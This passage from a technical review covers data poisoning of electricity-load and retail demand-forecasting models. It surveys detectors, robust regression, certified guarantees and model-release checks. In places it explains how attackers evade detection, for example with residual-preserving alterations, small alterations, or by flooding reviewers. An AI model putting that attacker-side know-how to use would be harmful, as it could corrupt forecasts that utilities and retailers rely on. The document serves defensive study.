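Yue, Hong and Wang (2019), in *Descriptive Analytics Based Anomaly Detection for Cybersecure Load Forecasting*, developed a detector for long false sequences. It runs a combination of tests, uses a forecasting model to replace the values they flag, and repeats both steps until it finds nothing new. Once the first and last false hours have been replaced with realistic values, the false hours next to them become the new edges of the sequence and are easier to find.

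Yue's 2018 presentation gives results from 500 simulated samples for different kinds of attack. The table compares running the combined tests once with the more sensitive setting of the repeated version.

| Size of alteration | False values missed, single run | False values missed, repeated runs | False flags, single run | False flags, repeated runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10% | 67.1% | 62.5% | 4.9% | 2.1% |
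| 10–20% | 42.5% | 30.8% | 4.7% | 3.0% |
| 20–30% | 27.4% | 6.9% | 5.0% | 3.1% |
| 30–40% | 19.6% | 2.8% | 5.8% | 3.9% |
| 40–50% | 15.7% | 1.5% | 6.6% | 4.7% |

Repeating the tests helps a lot against alterations above 20%, but a patient attacker would choose smaller ones. Raising 30% of the records by 5% on average would shift the benchmark load model's forecasts by about 1.5%. If the detector missed 62.5% of the false values and replaced the rest perfectly, the shift would still be about 0.9%. A simpler test in the same comparison missed 99.98% of the false values in the smallest range.

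At a rate of 3%, a clean year of hourly data would produce about 260 false flags. The simulations altered the kind of load records that a model trains on. However, Yue reports no comparison between a model retrained on the repaired history and one retrained on the false history, so the results show how well the detector finds alterations but not how much it improves the next forecast.

Cui, Wang and Yue (2019), in *Machine Learning-Based Anomaly Detection for Load Forecasting Under Cyberattacks*, compare readings with neural network forecasts and also identify the type of attack. Knowing the type could help the owner repair the data. For example, if the detector correctly concludes that someone multiplied a stretch of readings by 1.2, the owner can divide them by 1.2 and keep the genuine variation.

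Real changes in demand can trigger all these detectors. *A resilient cyber physical demand forecasting system for critical infrastructures* (2022) notes that treating every drastic change in demand patterns as an attack often produces an extremely high false alarm rate. *Cyber Risk Identification and Classification‐Based Load Forecasting Tool* (2025) gives the example of Delhi, where load changes during the pandemic could resemble an attack.

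### High accuracy on a different problem

Several recent detectors have reported accuracies of about 99%, but they were tested on forecast-time attacks, so these figures are weak evidence of how well they would find poisoned data in a load history. For example, *Design, Detection, and Countermeasure of Frequency Spectrum Attack* (2024) reports an accuracy of 98.7% for its detector. The attack splits four days of load data into regular cycles, changes the size of the two strongest and recombines them, keeping each cycle within the range found in genuine data. The researchers fed the altered data to a neural network already trained on genuine New York loads from 2020.

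The detector classifies four-day stretches of data as genuine, attacked or noisy, using their average and two measures of how much the load varies. It learned from labelled examples of this particular attack, and an owner wouldn't have such examples for a new attack. The attack was also not subtle, since it could make a cycle up to nine times larger.

The test data may also have been too similar to the training data. A year contains only about 90 separate four-day stretches, but the study uses 1,648, so they must overlap heavily. If the researchers split them at random between training and testing, the detector was trained on near-copies of many test examples.

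Another detector, by Chen et al., was 98.98% accurate on New England loads from 2012 to 2014. It removes the seasonal pattern, uses a neural network to reconstruct what remains and flags values that the network reconstructs badly. It then replaces them with historical averages for the same point in the cycle and screens the result again for abrupt changes. The false data were in the test sets, and the abstract gives no false-alarm rate. Without one, the accuracy is hard to interpret, because a detector that never flags anything is 99% accurate if 1% of readings are false.

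Madabhushi and Dewri (2025) report much less encouraging figures for both rates. They trained neural networks on clean readings from one household to predict each minute's consumption from the previous 60 minutes. They created 2,000 attacks that added 1–100 kW to 5–100% of the minutes in a test year. The simplest network detected 55% of the false readings and raised false alarms on 48% of the genuine ones, which is little better than flagging half the data at random. A more complex network detected 51% of the false readings and raised false alarms on 44% of the genuine ones.

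After a few false readings, the input to a detector built from a forecasting model contains the attack, so the detector predicts more high consumption and accepts the next false reading. When the attack stops, the detector keeps predicting high consumption and flags the genuine readings. Madabhushi and Dewri reduced this problem by retraining the networks with 5% of the examples altered. They added 4–13 kW to the last reading in each but kept the correct answer, so the networks learned not to follow a sudden surge. This improved the simplest network's performance by 70%, though some attacks still escaped detection.

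Unlike a live detector, one used before retraining can also check a suspicious value against the readings that came after it. For solar forecasts, Babayomi and Kim (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Federated Learning for Cyber-Resilient Microgrid Energy Management*, suggest a detector that considers how uncertain the prediction is as well as how badly the data fit. This should help avoid false flags when output is naturally hard to predict.

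### A false wind history that passed

Zhang, Lin and Wang (2020), in *Robustness of Short-Term Wind Power Forecasting against False Data Injection Attacks*, altered training data. They studied electricity supply, but the method would work on demand records too. Their anomaly detector fits the history by least squares and looks for large residuals. The attacker adds a combination of the detector's input columns to the recorded wind power. As in the holiday example, this leaves the residuals unchanged, so the detector misses the alteration, however large it is. Liang and colleagues' attack on load data also got past an outlier detector.

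Zhang, Lin and Wang trained six forecasting models on altered histories from ten wind farms. In one set of tests with 18 months of data, altering 20% of the records raised the forecast error by 1.5%, while altering all of them raised it by 25%. With six months of data, the increases were 3% and 45%. Altering all the wind power records worsened forecasts of the likely range of output by 27–39%, compared with at most 2.6% for altering all the wind speeds.

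With thousands of records and only a few columns, an attacker limited to a random fifth of the records would usually find no alteration that leaves the residuals exactly unchanged. The study therefore gives weaker evidence about partly altered histories than about an intruder who can rewrite the whole history. A utility that had kept an earlier copy would detect such an intruder at once from the list of changed rows.

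### Detectors that learn from poisoned data

An attacker can also poison a detector when its owner retrains it, as in the boiling frog attack on network traffic.

Takiddin, Ismail and colleagues examined this problem in electricity theft detectors in *Robust Electricity Theft Detection Against Data Poisoning Attacks in Smart Grids*. They used 18 months of half-hourly readings from 3,000 Irish homes and simulated six kinds of theft, such as reporting a fixed fraction of consumption or reporting zero for part of the day. They poisoned the training data by labelling some of the thefts as honest consumption. A utility could mislabel thefts in the same way by accident, because a thief the detector misses goes into the next training set as an honest customer.

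The table compares the best of seven ordinary detectors with a more robust design that passes the data through three kinds of neural network in sequence.

| Customers with poisoned data | Best ordinary detector: thefts detected | Best ordinary detector: false alarms | Three networks in sequence: thefts detected | Three networks in sequence: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 94.1% | 5.2% | 95.2% | 2.9% |
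| 10% | 90.2% | 9.2% | 94.3% | 3.7% |
| 20% | 85.8% | 13.5% | 93.3% | 4.7% |
| 30% | 80.8% | 18.4% | 92.2% | 5.8% |

When the data of 30% of customers was poisoned, the best ordinary detector missed about three times as many thefts and wrongly flagged more than three times as many honest customers. Detectors trained on one customer's data did slightly worse than those trained on all customers' data.

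Takiddin and colleagues justify these poisoning rates by noting that ordinary detectors miss 6–20% of thieves even when trained on correct labels. That is a share of thieves, so if 1% of customers steal and the detector misses a fifth of them, only 0.2% of all customers have false labels. Rates of 10–30% would require very widespread theft or a deliberate attack.

Bhattacharjee, Islam and Abedzadeh (2022), in *Robust Anomaly based Attack Detection in Smart Grids under Data Poisoning Attacks*, poisoned a detector that uses no labels. It monitors 200 homes together, using the ratio of the harmonic mean of their consumption to the ordinary mean. The harmonic mean gives more weight to small values. If two homes use 1 and 3 kW, the ordinary mean is 2, the harmonic mean is 1.5 and the ratio is 0.75. If an attacker subtracts 0.5 kW from each reading, the ratio falls to 0.56. The real detector first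 transforms the readings to make the ratio steadier, then adds up unusual deviations over several days and raises an alarm if the total crosses an upper or lower threshold learned from past data.

The researchers trained the detector on readings from 2014 and 2015. They lowered the readings of 20–70% of the meters by 50–300 W from April to June 2014. This made the detector less sensitive in both directions. As expected, its lower threshold became too low. Its upper threshold also became too high, because the false data pulled down the expected ratio for those months and made the genuine 2015 readings look unusually high.

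They also tried an attack by an insider who alters the detector's stored deviations instead of the meter readings. In some tests, the insider changed at most four deviations. The owner should therefore protect a detector's thresholds and working data as carefully as the load history.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues' best defence was to learn the thresholds with a Cauchy loss, a measure of error under which extreme values have little influence. It gave the smallest losses from later undetected attacks, but with no poisoning it raised a false alarm about every 45 days, compared with at most about one a year when they used squared or absolute errors. That rate, about eight a year, would be manageable for 200 homes, but a utility monitoring a million homes in groups of 200 would have about 110 false alarms a day.

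A safer option is to train the detector only on trusted reference data, if there is enough of it. The owner can also keep an earlier version of the detector and run both versions on the same history. If the new version accepts many records that the old one flags, the owner should find out why before using the new version.

### Why most flags are false

Suppose a retailer checks 10,000 product histories before each retraining, and an attacker has poisoned ten of them. The detector finds 98% of poisoned histories and wrongly flags 2% of clean ones. It will flag about ten poisoned histories (0.98 × 10 = 9.8) and about 200 clean ones (0.02 × 9,990 = 199.8). Fewer than 5% of the flags are real. In general, the share of flags that are real is

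$$\frac{pD}{pD+(1-p)F}$$

where *p* is the share of histories that are poisoned, *D* the detection rate and *F* the false-alarm rate.

This problem is often missed in testing because test data contain far more attacks than real data would. Takiddin and colleagues balanced their data so that thefts were about as common as honest readings, and 95.6% of their best detector's alarms were correct. If one reading in 1,000 were a theft, only about 3% of the alarms would be correct at the same detection and false-alarm rates.

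The number of flags is not much of a warning either. The retailer would get about 200 without an attacker, and ordinary variation could easily make that 185 or 215, so ten more would go unnoticed. Examining every flag, at 15 minutes each, would take more than 50 hours, which is unrealistic for a company that retrains weekly.

A second check that uses different evidence makes the list manageable. Suppose the team compares all the flagged products with delivery records, and this confirms the flags on 90% of the poisoned histories and 5% of the clean ones. About nine poisoned and ten clean histories remain, so almost half the remaining flags are correct. A second statistical detector would help much less if it used the same sales data, because a promotion or a stock shortage would probably cause both detectors to flag the same clean histories.

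The team should also look at where the flags are. If one supplier's login feeds 20 of the histories and false flags are independent, five or more of those 20 would be flagged by chance only about once in 26,000 cases. However, one promotion can cause several flags at once, so the team should check the promotion calendar first. Reviewers can then start with the records that most influence important forecasts, such as those for hot afternoons or perishable goods. For a suspected backdoor, SafeTime's search for repeated patterns is more suitable than a general anomaly score.

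### Dropping, replacing or holding flagged records

After a detector flags a record, the team can drop it, replace it or hold it back for review. *Detect, Repair and Audit* (2026) notes that some existing detectors give a warning without specifying how to repair the data. Its system combines detection with automatic repair and uses a language model to prepare an audit for a person to confirm. The system repairs inputs at forecast time, when a forecast is due within minutes. A team preparing to retrain usually has more time and can choose more carefully.

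Dropping records is simple, but an attacker can use it to remove genuine data. In the five-day example, the honest days had the largest residuals, so deleting them made the forecast worse. Dropping records also removes rare conditions, even if nobody has falsified anything. Suppose a history contains 40 hours above 33 °C and the detector rejects 30 of them because such loads are unusual. The next model will then forecast heatwaves from only ten hours of data.

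Replacing a record keeps the history complete but makes it depend on how the replacement is estimated. An attacker may therefore be able to distort the history just by deleting readings. Suppose an intruder deletes the readings for the three hottest afternoons, when the true load was 1,000 MW. If the meter-data routine fills the gaps with the average of recent similar weekdays, 900 MW, the history will understate the load on those afternoons by 10%. If an earlier attack corrupted the model that supplies the replacements, they will preserve its error even when the new readings are genuine.

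Replacing altered data rarely restores the original exactly. The frequency study replaced the altered cycles with typical ones, which reduced the average forecast error from 0.135 to 0.053 in normalised units. The attack had roughly tripled the error, so it remained somewhat above normal after the repair. Estimated replacements also tend to vary less than real demand, so a retailer that uses many of them may set its safety stock too low.

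Holding records for review avoids both problems for a while, but an attacker can overwhelm the reviewers. Someone with many customer accounts could place odd but harmless orders for thousands of products, then place the false orders intended to skew the forecast once staff start approving flagged records in bulk. Holding records can also keep genuine growth out of the history for months. A time limit helps, as long as records don't enter the training data automatically when it expires.

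Whichever method the team chooses, it should store the original value, the flag and any replacement in separate columns so it can reverse the decision later. It should also count the dropped and estimated records for each important condition, because even 2% of all records could include most of the hot afternoons. The best replacement is a measurement from an independent source, such as a substation meter or a delivery note. If there isn't one and the record matters to a forecast where errors are expensive, it is usually better to hold the record for review than to let the detector decide.

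## Fitting the model so that altered records count for less

Detectors miss many small alterations, so some false records will probably reach the training table. Ordinary least squares gives the most influence to the records that fit worst, because it squares each residual. The owner can limit the damage by using robust regression instead, which reduces the influence of those records.

### Why a median holds when a mean fails

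Suppose five readings under the same conditions are 98, 99, 100, 101 and 102 MW. Their mean and median are both 100. If an attacker changes the last reading to 1,000, the mean rises to 279.6 but the median stays at 100. If the attacker changes the two lowest readings to 1,000 instead, the median rises only to 102, which is still one of the real readings. An attacker who changes three readings can set the median to any value.

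The breakdown point is the largest share of corrupted data at which an estimate is still sure to stay close to the truth. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Reducing Certified Regression to Certified Classification for General Poisoning Attacks*, put it at 0 for the mean and 50% for the median. No method that treats all records alike can have a breakdown point above 50%, because the altered records could then be a majority that agree with one another. The trimmed means used in federated learning apply the same idea to the updates from each site.

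The mean is the value with the smallest sum of squared distances to the readings, and the median is the value with the smallest sum of absolute distances. Absolute-error regression, also called L1 regression, extends the median to a model with inputs:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \sum_i |r_i|,\qquad r_i=y_i-x_i^{\top}\theta$$

where *r* is the residual. The median's protection only partly carries over, because records with unusual inputs have more influence on a fitted line. In the earlier five-day example, absolute-error regression picks the attacker's line and forecasts 140 at 35 °C, which is worse than the 137 from least squares.

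### Shrinking the influence of large residuals

Huber's method, a classic of robust statistics, treats small residuals as least squares does and large ones as absolute-error regression does. With a threshold *h*, each record adds this loss:

$$\rho(r)=\begin{cases} r^2/2 & \text{if } |r|\le h\\ h|r|-h^2/2 & \text{if } |r|>h\end{cases}$$

A computer can minimise this with iteratively reweighted least squares. It fits the model, gives each record a weight based on its residual, refits with those weights and repeats until the answer settles. Huber's weight is 1 up to the threshold and *h*/|*r*| beyond it. The bisquare weight falls to zero at a cut-off *c*:

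$$w(r)=\left(1-\frac{r^2}{c^2}\right)^2\ \text{if } |r|<c,\qquad w(r)=0\ \text{otherwise}$$

Song and Wang, whose simulated attacks on New England loads appeared earlier, designed a newer method for the same purpose. It estimates an alteration *z* for every record while fitting the model:

$$\min_{\theta,z}\ \frac12\sum_i (r_i-z_i)^2+h^2\sum_i\left|\frac{z_i}{r_i}\right|$$

The second term is roughly a penalty for each record that the method treats as altered. With the best choice of *z*, a record with residual *r* adds a loss of *r*²/2 up to the threshold and *h*² − *h*⁴/(2*r*²) beyond it. No record can therefore add more than *h*² to the total, however much it was altered.

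The table compares how strongly a single record influences the fit, measured as its weight times its residual. The threshold is 10 MW and the bisquare cut-off is 40 MW. In absolute-error regression, every record influences the fit equally strongly.

| Residual | Least squares | Huber | Bisquare | Song and Wang |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 MW | 5 | 5 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 10 MW | 10 | 10 | 8.8 | 10 |
| 20 MW | 20 | 10 | 11.3 | 1.3 |
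| 50 MW | 50 | 10 | 0 | 0.1 |

A method that gives almost no weight to records with large residuals needs a good first fit. If the first fit is poor, unaltered records can have the largest residuals and the method may discard them, a problem statisticians call swamping. Song and Wang reduce a record's influence gradually instead of deleting it, partly to avoid this. Without an attack, their method's average MAPE on the New England data was 4.10%, practically the same as the ordinary benchmark's. They report that the method makes load forecasts substantially more robust to altered records.

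*Ensuring Cyberattack-Resilient Load Forecasting with A Robust Statistical Method* (Jiao, Tang and colleagues, 2019) adapts Huber's method to protect load forecasts from alterations that detectors miss. The adapted version did better than the classic one in various settings of a large simulation, but the abstract doesn't give the size of the improvement.

### Weighted support vector regression

Support vector regression ignores residuals smaller than a tolerance δ and counts only the excess of larger ones. Luo, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *A robust support vector regression model for electric load forecasting*, added weights to reduce the influence of altered records. They first run absolute-error regression and use its residuals to calculate a weight for each record:

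$$\beta_i=\exp\left(-\frac{\big||r_i|-m\big|}{s}\right)$$

Here *m* is the median size of the residuals, and *s* is the median distance of those sizes from *m*. The final model is a quadratic surface *q*(*x*) = ½*x*ᵀ*Wx* + *b*ᵀ*x* + *c*, in which *W* has entries only on its diagonal. The fit solves

$$\min_{W,b,c}\ \sum_i\beta_i\Big(\|Wx_i+b\|^2+C\max\big(0,\ |y_i-q(x_i)|-\delta\big)\Big)$$

The first term discourages a steep surface, which might follow noise in the data, and *C* sets how much the errors count against it.

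The weights are highest for records at a typical distance from the first fit, even if other records lie closer to it. This helps when the first fit is wrong. Suppose the true load is about 100 MW and an attacker has raised seven of eleven readings by an average of 50 MW. The first fit is the median, which is 120 MW.

| Reading | Status | Distance from 120 | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | Altered | 30 | 0.37 |
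| 99 | Honest | 21 | 1.00 |
| 100 (twice) | Honest | 20 | 0.89 each |
| 101 | Honest | 19 | 0.80 |
| 120 | Altered | 0 | 0.10 |
| 140 | Altered | 20 | 0.89 |
| 150 | Altered | 30 | 0.37 |
| 170 | Altered | 50 | 0.04 |
| 180 | Altered | 60 | 0.01 |
| 200 | Altered | 80 | 0.00 |

The mean of the readings is 131.8, but the value with the smallest weighted sum of absolute errors is 100, the true load. The unaltered readings are a minority, but they are close together, so they lie at nearly the same distance from the inaccurate first fit and all get high weights. The altered readings are spread out, and most get low weights. If the attacker had changed all seven altered readings to 150, they would be the tightest cluster, and no method of this kind could identify which group was unaltered.

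### How the methods performed on altered load data

An early comparison, *Benchmarking Robustness of Load Forecasting Models under Data Integrity Attacks*, tested four models that were not designed to resist attacks. Support vector regression was the most robust, followed closely by linear regression, and fuzzy interaction regression was the least robust. All four models, including a neural network, failed under large attacks.

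Luo and colleagues tested robust methods on hourly loads from the Global Energy Forecasting Competition 2012 (GEFCom2012). They trained each model on loads from 2005 and 2006, after altering a random share of them, and measured its error on the unaltered 2007 loads. The alterations raised loads by 50% on average, with a standard deviation of 50 percentage points. The table shows the MAPE for the total of all 20 zones, averaged over ten runs for each attack.

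| Share altered | Ordinary regression | Bisquare reweighting | Absolute-error regression | Support vector regression | Weighted support vector regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.22% | 5.30% | 5.33% | 6.31% | 5.38% |
| 40% | 17.41% | 5.23% | 5.19% | 6.91% | 5.27% |
| 50% | 22.66% | 10.44% | 5.97% | 8.87% | 5.60% |
| 60% | 27.36% | 21.93% | 10.35% | 12.93% | 5.81% |
| 70% | 32.52% | 29.19% | 20.56% | 19.77% | 9.58% |
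| 80% | 37.20% | 35.27% | 31.18% | 28.73% | 19.28% |
| 90% | 41.98% | 40.97% | 39.62% | 37.25% | 32.14% |

Under the *k* times *m* rule, ordinary regression should forecast 20% too high when 40% of the records are altered and 45% too high when 90% are. The measured errors are about three percentage points smaller, probably because the unattacked model forecast 2007 about 2% too low. Raising every training load by 2.5% on average improved the model's MAPE from 5.22% to 5.09%.

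Absolute-error regression can stay accurate with more than half the records altered because some alterations lower the load instead of raising it. The alterations have a mean of 50% and a standard deviation of 50 points, so about 16% of the altered loads go down. When the attacker alters 60% of the records, about 10% of all records are too low, 40% are unaltered and 50% are too high. The median then lies at the upper edge of the unaltered records. At 70%, it falls among the raised records, about 22% above the true load, which is close to the measured error.

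These results therefore depend heavily on how uneven the alterations are. When Luo and colleagues altered 70% of the loads by the same average amount but halved the standard deviation to 25 points, the weighted model's MAPE rose from 9.58% to 28.25%, not far below ordinary regression's 32.43%. A real attacker could raise every chosen record by the same percentage.

Small alterations are also hard to defend against. When the researchers altered every record, by 10% on average, the weighted model's MAPE was 8.31% and ordinary regression's was 8.88%. In another test, they lowered 40% of the loads by a fixed percentage. The weighted model did worse when the reduction was 20% (a MAPE of 6.88%) than when it was 60% (6.23%), probably because moderate alterations look more like normal variation.

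Results for a regional total can look better than those for its parts. When Luo and colleagues lowered 70% of the New England loads by 30% on average, the weighted model's MAPE for the region was 4.86%, compared with 19.06% for ordinary regression. Under the same attack, the weighted model's MAPE ranged from 7.0% to 18.4% across 18 individual zones in the competition data. Weighting hardly helped in the worst of these zones, where the MAPE was 18.4% with the weighted model and 20.7% with ordinary regression.

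### TRIM

Jagielski and colleagues designed TRIM to defend against the optimised attacks described earlier. It looks for the model and the set of records that fit each other best:

$$\min_{\theta,\,I}\ \sum_{i\in I} r_i(\theta)^2\qquad\text{with } |I|=n$$

where *I* is the set of records that TRIM keeps and *n* is the number of honest records. Models that penalise large coefficients add their usual penalty. Trying every possible set would take far too long, so TRIM starts by fitting the model to *n* records picked at random. It then calculates the residuals of all the records, keeps the *n* with the smallest ones and refits the model. It repeats these steps until the error stops changing, which took a few dozen rounds at most in the researchers' tests.

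In those tests, TRIM's mean squared error was within 1% of the unpoisoned model's on health, loan and house-price data with up to 20% poisoned records. Older defences did much worse. In one house-price test, the attack multiplied the error by about 60, and Huber's method more than tripled the poisoned model's error. RANSAC, which repeatedly fits a model to random subsets and looks for one with few outliers, left 4.66 times the original error. A method that rejects records when they worsen a trial model raised the poisoned model's error by 18%. The attack's records resembled genuine ones, so methods that look for obvious outliers missed them.

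TRIM requires the number of poisoned records as an input, which the model's owner can only guess. Too low a guess leaves poisoned records in the fit, while too high a guess removes genuine ones. For example, an owner who assumes that 5% of records are poisoned in two clean years of hourly data will discard the 876 genuine hours that fit worst.

TRIM also has a mathematical guarantee. If an attacker adds 20 records to every 100 honest ones, the best solution to TRIM's optimisation problem fits at least 80 of the 100 honest ones with a mean squared error no more than 1.25 times that of the clean model. The guarantee doesn't cover the other 20 honest records, which could include every heatwave. It also applies only to the best solution, which TRIM's step-by-step procedure may not find. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues found that under stealthier attacks, TRIM can leave a model less accurate than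 no defence would.

### Guarantees against a limited number of alterations

Certified regression gives a limit that holds for any attack on up to a stated number of records, whereas the results above show how methods performed against particular attacks.

*Certifying Data-Bias Robustness in Linear Regression* (2022) determines exactly whether a linear regression prediction is vulnerable when someone changes a fixed number of training outcomes by small amounts. The record weights introduced earlier show why this is possible for least squares. If the five largest weights in a heatwave forecast, ignoring their signs, add up to 0.04, an attacker who can change any five loads by at most 100 MW each can move the forecast by at most 4 MW.

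Hammoudeh and Lowd's approach works with any type of model. They divide the training data into *T* separate blocks, train a model on each and use the median of the models' forecasts. If *V* of the models forecast at or below some limit, the median will stay there as long as the number of corrupted models is no more than

$$R=V-\left\lceil\frac{T}{2}\right\rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 25 models, 20 of which forecast no more than 1,100 MW, *R* is 20 − 13 = 7. An attacker who corrupts any seven models, however badly, can't push the final forecast above 1,100 MW.

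If each altered record affects only one block, seven altered records are also harmless. In a load history, one reading can enter hundreds of training windows, so the owner should build the blocks from whole stretches of time and drop windows that cross block boundaries. An attacker who falsifies a long stretch may then corrupt only a few models. Eight false readings in eight different blocks would exceed the guarantee, although the actual damage would probably be small.

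The researchers also certify a simpler forecaster, which predicts the median outcome of the *k* most similar past records. A utility could use it to forecast load from similar days. If 14 of the 15 most similar days had loads of 1,100 MW or less, an attacker would have to replace at least seven of the 15 to push the forecast above that level.

Hammoudeh and Lowd tested their methods on house and diamond prices, temperatures, life expectancy and spam, using linear models or boosted decision trees in the blocks. On house prices in Ames, Iowa, the best ensemble guaranteed that half its predictions would stay within 15% of the true price despite changes to 1% of the training set. The models in that ensemble shared some data, and its guarantee covers only the removal of records, so it suits fake orders added to a database, which the owner could in principle remove, better than meter readings changed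 in place. The similar-records method guaranteed 30% of its predictions despite changes to 4% of the training set.

Splitting the data into the largest number of blocks reduced the share of accurate predictions by up to 28%, even without an attack. A load forecast would probably lose the most accuracy in rare conditions. If a history has 40 hours above 33 °C and is split among 25 models, each model gets fewer than two of those hours on average.

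In *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training*, Sosnin, Müller and colleagues (2024) derive guarantees for neural networks without changing the training method. They keep a lower and an upper limit for every parameter. At each training step, they calculate the smallest and largest update that the permitted alterations could cause, and move the limits accordingly. The final limits contain every model the attacker could have produced, so they also give a range for each forecast.

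One of their tests used household electricity data and a small network with 50 neurons in its hidden layer. The guaranteed error grew with the number and size of the alterations and with the width and depth of the network. The method assumes the worst case for every parameter at once, which no real attack could achieve, so its ranges are wider than necessary. Useful guarantees often require larger batches (the groups of records the network learns from at each step) and fewer passes through the data than usual. The limit on the attacker's alterations applies to each batch, not to the whole dataset.

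### Neural networks and decision trees

Published tests of robust fitting on poisoned neural networks or decision trees for demand forecasting seem scarce. Much of the research on neural networks concerns attacks on the inputs a model receives when it forecasts. In *Enabling Cyberattack-Resilient Load Forecasting through Adversarial Machine Learning*, Tang, Jiao and colleagues multiply some of the training inputs by random factors but keep the true loads as targets. This teaches a network to tolerate false live inputs, but it assumes that the owner knows the true loads, and poisoning would corrupt the records of them. According to earlier research summarised in *Does Demand Response Increase Vulnerability to Cyber Attacks by Adversarial Data Modifications?* (2026), this kind of adversarial training can also reduce accuracy.

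In principle, the robust losses above also work for these models. In the earlier tree example, the false loads lowered a group's mean by 4%. The group's median would fall much less if the true loads were similar to each other. The attacker could still affect the tests that sort records into groups, so using medians within groups would not protect the whole tree.

### When the attacker chooses the records

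The main objection to the load-forecasting benchmarks is that they alter records at random, whereas a real attacker can choose records and alterations that keep the residuals small. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their attacks are only a small portion of those possible. They suggest further research on slowly growing bias and on attacks on weather data, calendar data and peak periods.

Robust fitting can't help when the attacker adds *Xc* to the recorded loads, as in the earlier holiday example. The parameters θ + *c* then have the same residuals on the false history as θ had on the true one. The estimates from absolute-error regression, Huber's method, bisquare reweighting and TRIM without a penalty term depend only on the residuals, so they would all shift by *c*, as the least-squares estimate does, and produce the same error on the next holiday.

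An attacker who can alter only some of the 16 holidays has a harder task. Lowering seven of them by 300 cases reduces the least-squares holiday forecast by about 131 cases but hardly changes the forecast from absolute-error regression. Lowering nine reduces the absolute-error forecast by almost the full 300, even though those nine days are only 1.2% of a two-year history. The breakdown point of one half therefore applies to the records that determine a particular forecast, which may be a tiny fraction of the whole history.

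Robust fitting can also discard genuine extremes. Suppose a product sells about 100 units in an ordinary week and 200 in each of ten promotion weeks over two years. If the model has no promotion column, absolute-error regression forecasts about 100 units every week and treats the promotions as outliers. The same can happen in a heatwave if demand rises faster than the model's temperature curve allows. The average error over a year would barely show the problem because so few records are affected.

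The usual remedy is to add a column for the unusual condition. With a promotion column, the model can fit both ordinary and promotion weeks, and the promotion records no longer look like outliers. But the promotion forecast now depends on ten records, so an attacker needs to alter only six of them to control it. Trusted reference data for these few records helps more than a better fitting method, and it may be easy to get. For example, a distributor could check ten promotion weeks against delivery notes in an afternoon.

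### Choosing a method by what an attacker could reach

For each important forecast, the owner should estimate the share of records an attacker could alter. A shop manager may control 0.25% of a distributor's orders but nearly all the orders for a product that only that manager's shop sells.

If a few per cent of the records are altered, absolute-error regression or Huber's method is a sensible default against crude alterations. Standard software includes both, and absolute-error regression lost almost no accuracy on clean data in Luo and colleagues' tests. An owner who needs a firm limit on the effect of altered records, for example on a forecast that sets reserves, could use the median forecast from models trained on separate blocks of data, provided each block has enough data on the relevant conditions.

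If an attacker could alter up to about 40% of the relevant records, absolute-error regression offers the best combination of simplicity and supporting evidence. TRIM is worth testing alongside it if the owner can set a realistic upper limit on the number of poisoned records. Neither method is safe against carefully chosen alterations, so the owner also needs an independent source for the most influential records.

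When between 40% and 70% of the records have been altered, the weighted support vector model has the best published results, but those results depend on the alterations being uneven. In this range, the model is best treated as a way to limit damage while the owner looks for trusted data. If an intruder could rewrite the whole history, no fitting method is enough, and the owner has to restore the true records before fitting the model.

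Robust regression is a poor defence if a weather vendor slightly alters every temperature, because the altered records may have only small residuals. A second weather source would help more.

The model's owner can fit an ordinary and a robust model to the same history and compare their forecasts for hot afternoons, holidays and promotions. A large gap points to a few influential records that someone should check. A small gap is weaker evidence that the data is clean, because both models would make the same error if an attacker had altered every holiday.

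## Deciding whether to release a retrained model, and recovering from a poisoned one

Some false records will get past both the data checks and a robust fit. The release decision is then the last chance to stop a poisoned model before anyone uses it to schedule generators or order stock. An automatic release rule that scores models on recent records may choose the poisoned model because it matches the false data.

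### How a better score can promote a poisoned model

Suppose demand is 100 units a day, but an attacker has raised the records to 110. The current model was trained before the attack and forecasts 100. The retrained model has learned from the false records and forecasts 110. The release rule compares the two models on recent records and keeps the one with the lower MAPE.

| Demand figure used for scoring | Error of the sound model (forecast 100) | Error of the poisoned model (forecast 110) |
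|---|---|---|
| Recorded demand, 110 | 9.1% | 0% |
| True demand, 100 | 0% | 10% |

The rule releases the poisoned model, and the forecasts are then 10% too high.

The poisoned model can score better even if some of the records used for scoring are true. If a share *s* of them is false, the poisoned model's MAPE is 10% × (1 − *s*) and the sound model's is 9.1% × *s*, so the poisoned model scores better once *s* is above about 52%. If the owner scores models on only the last four weeks, an attacker who has already corrupted the training history needs to falsify little more than two of those weeks. A rule that handicaps the old model, as OpenSTEF's does, would release the poisoned one at an even lower share of false records.

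New England's forecasters weight several models by their accuracy over the past seven days. False readings could shift the weight towards whichever model matched them, even without a formal release. Adding more error measures doesn't help if they all use the same false demand figures, so the owner needs some figures that the attacker couldn't have changed.

### Testing the new model against the current one

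The tests should take place where the new model can't send forecasts to the scheduling program. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written with other US agencies and agencies from six allied countries, gives similar advice. Operational technology means systems that monitor or control physical equipment. CISA recommends testing an AI system first on infrastructure built for testing, and moving it into production only after enough tests outside production.

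The owner should begin by scoring both models on trusted reference data, such as substation readings from a separate system. A small amount can be enough to reveal a large bias. Suppose a model's errors on hot afternoons have a standard deviation of 4% of demand from one day to the next. The average signed error over *n* such days then has a standard error of

$$\frac{4\%}{\sqrt{n}}$$

With ten trusted days, the standard error is about 1.3%, so a 5% bias would be obvious. A 1% bias would take about 64 days to reach two standard errors. Comparing the two models on the same days is usually more sensitive, because unusual weather affects both and much of that error cancels out.

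Rare but costly conditions need their own scores, since they barely affect the annual MAPE. A utility might score hot afternoons, cold evenings and public holidays separately, and a distributor might do the same for promotions. Testing more conditions makes a sound model more likely to fail at least one by chance. If each of 30 independent tests wrongly fails a sound model 5% of the time, the chance of at least one failure is 79%. A failure on a single condition should therefore lead to a review rather than automatic rejection.

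The owner can use recent data to check whether the current model is out of date. If the new model does better on recent records but worse on trusted readings from the same weeks, the owner should hold it back and investigate the records. If the trusted readings also show that demand has risen to 110, the new model is right and should replace the old one.

### Limiting how far forecasts can move

Trusted data may not cover every important condition, but the owner can still give the current and retrained models the same fixed inputs, such as a 35 °C weekday at 5 p.m., and compare their forecasts. Past retrainings on sound data show how much the forecasts normally change, and a person should review any larger change.

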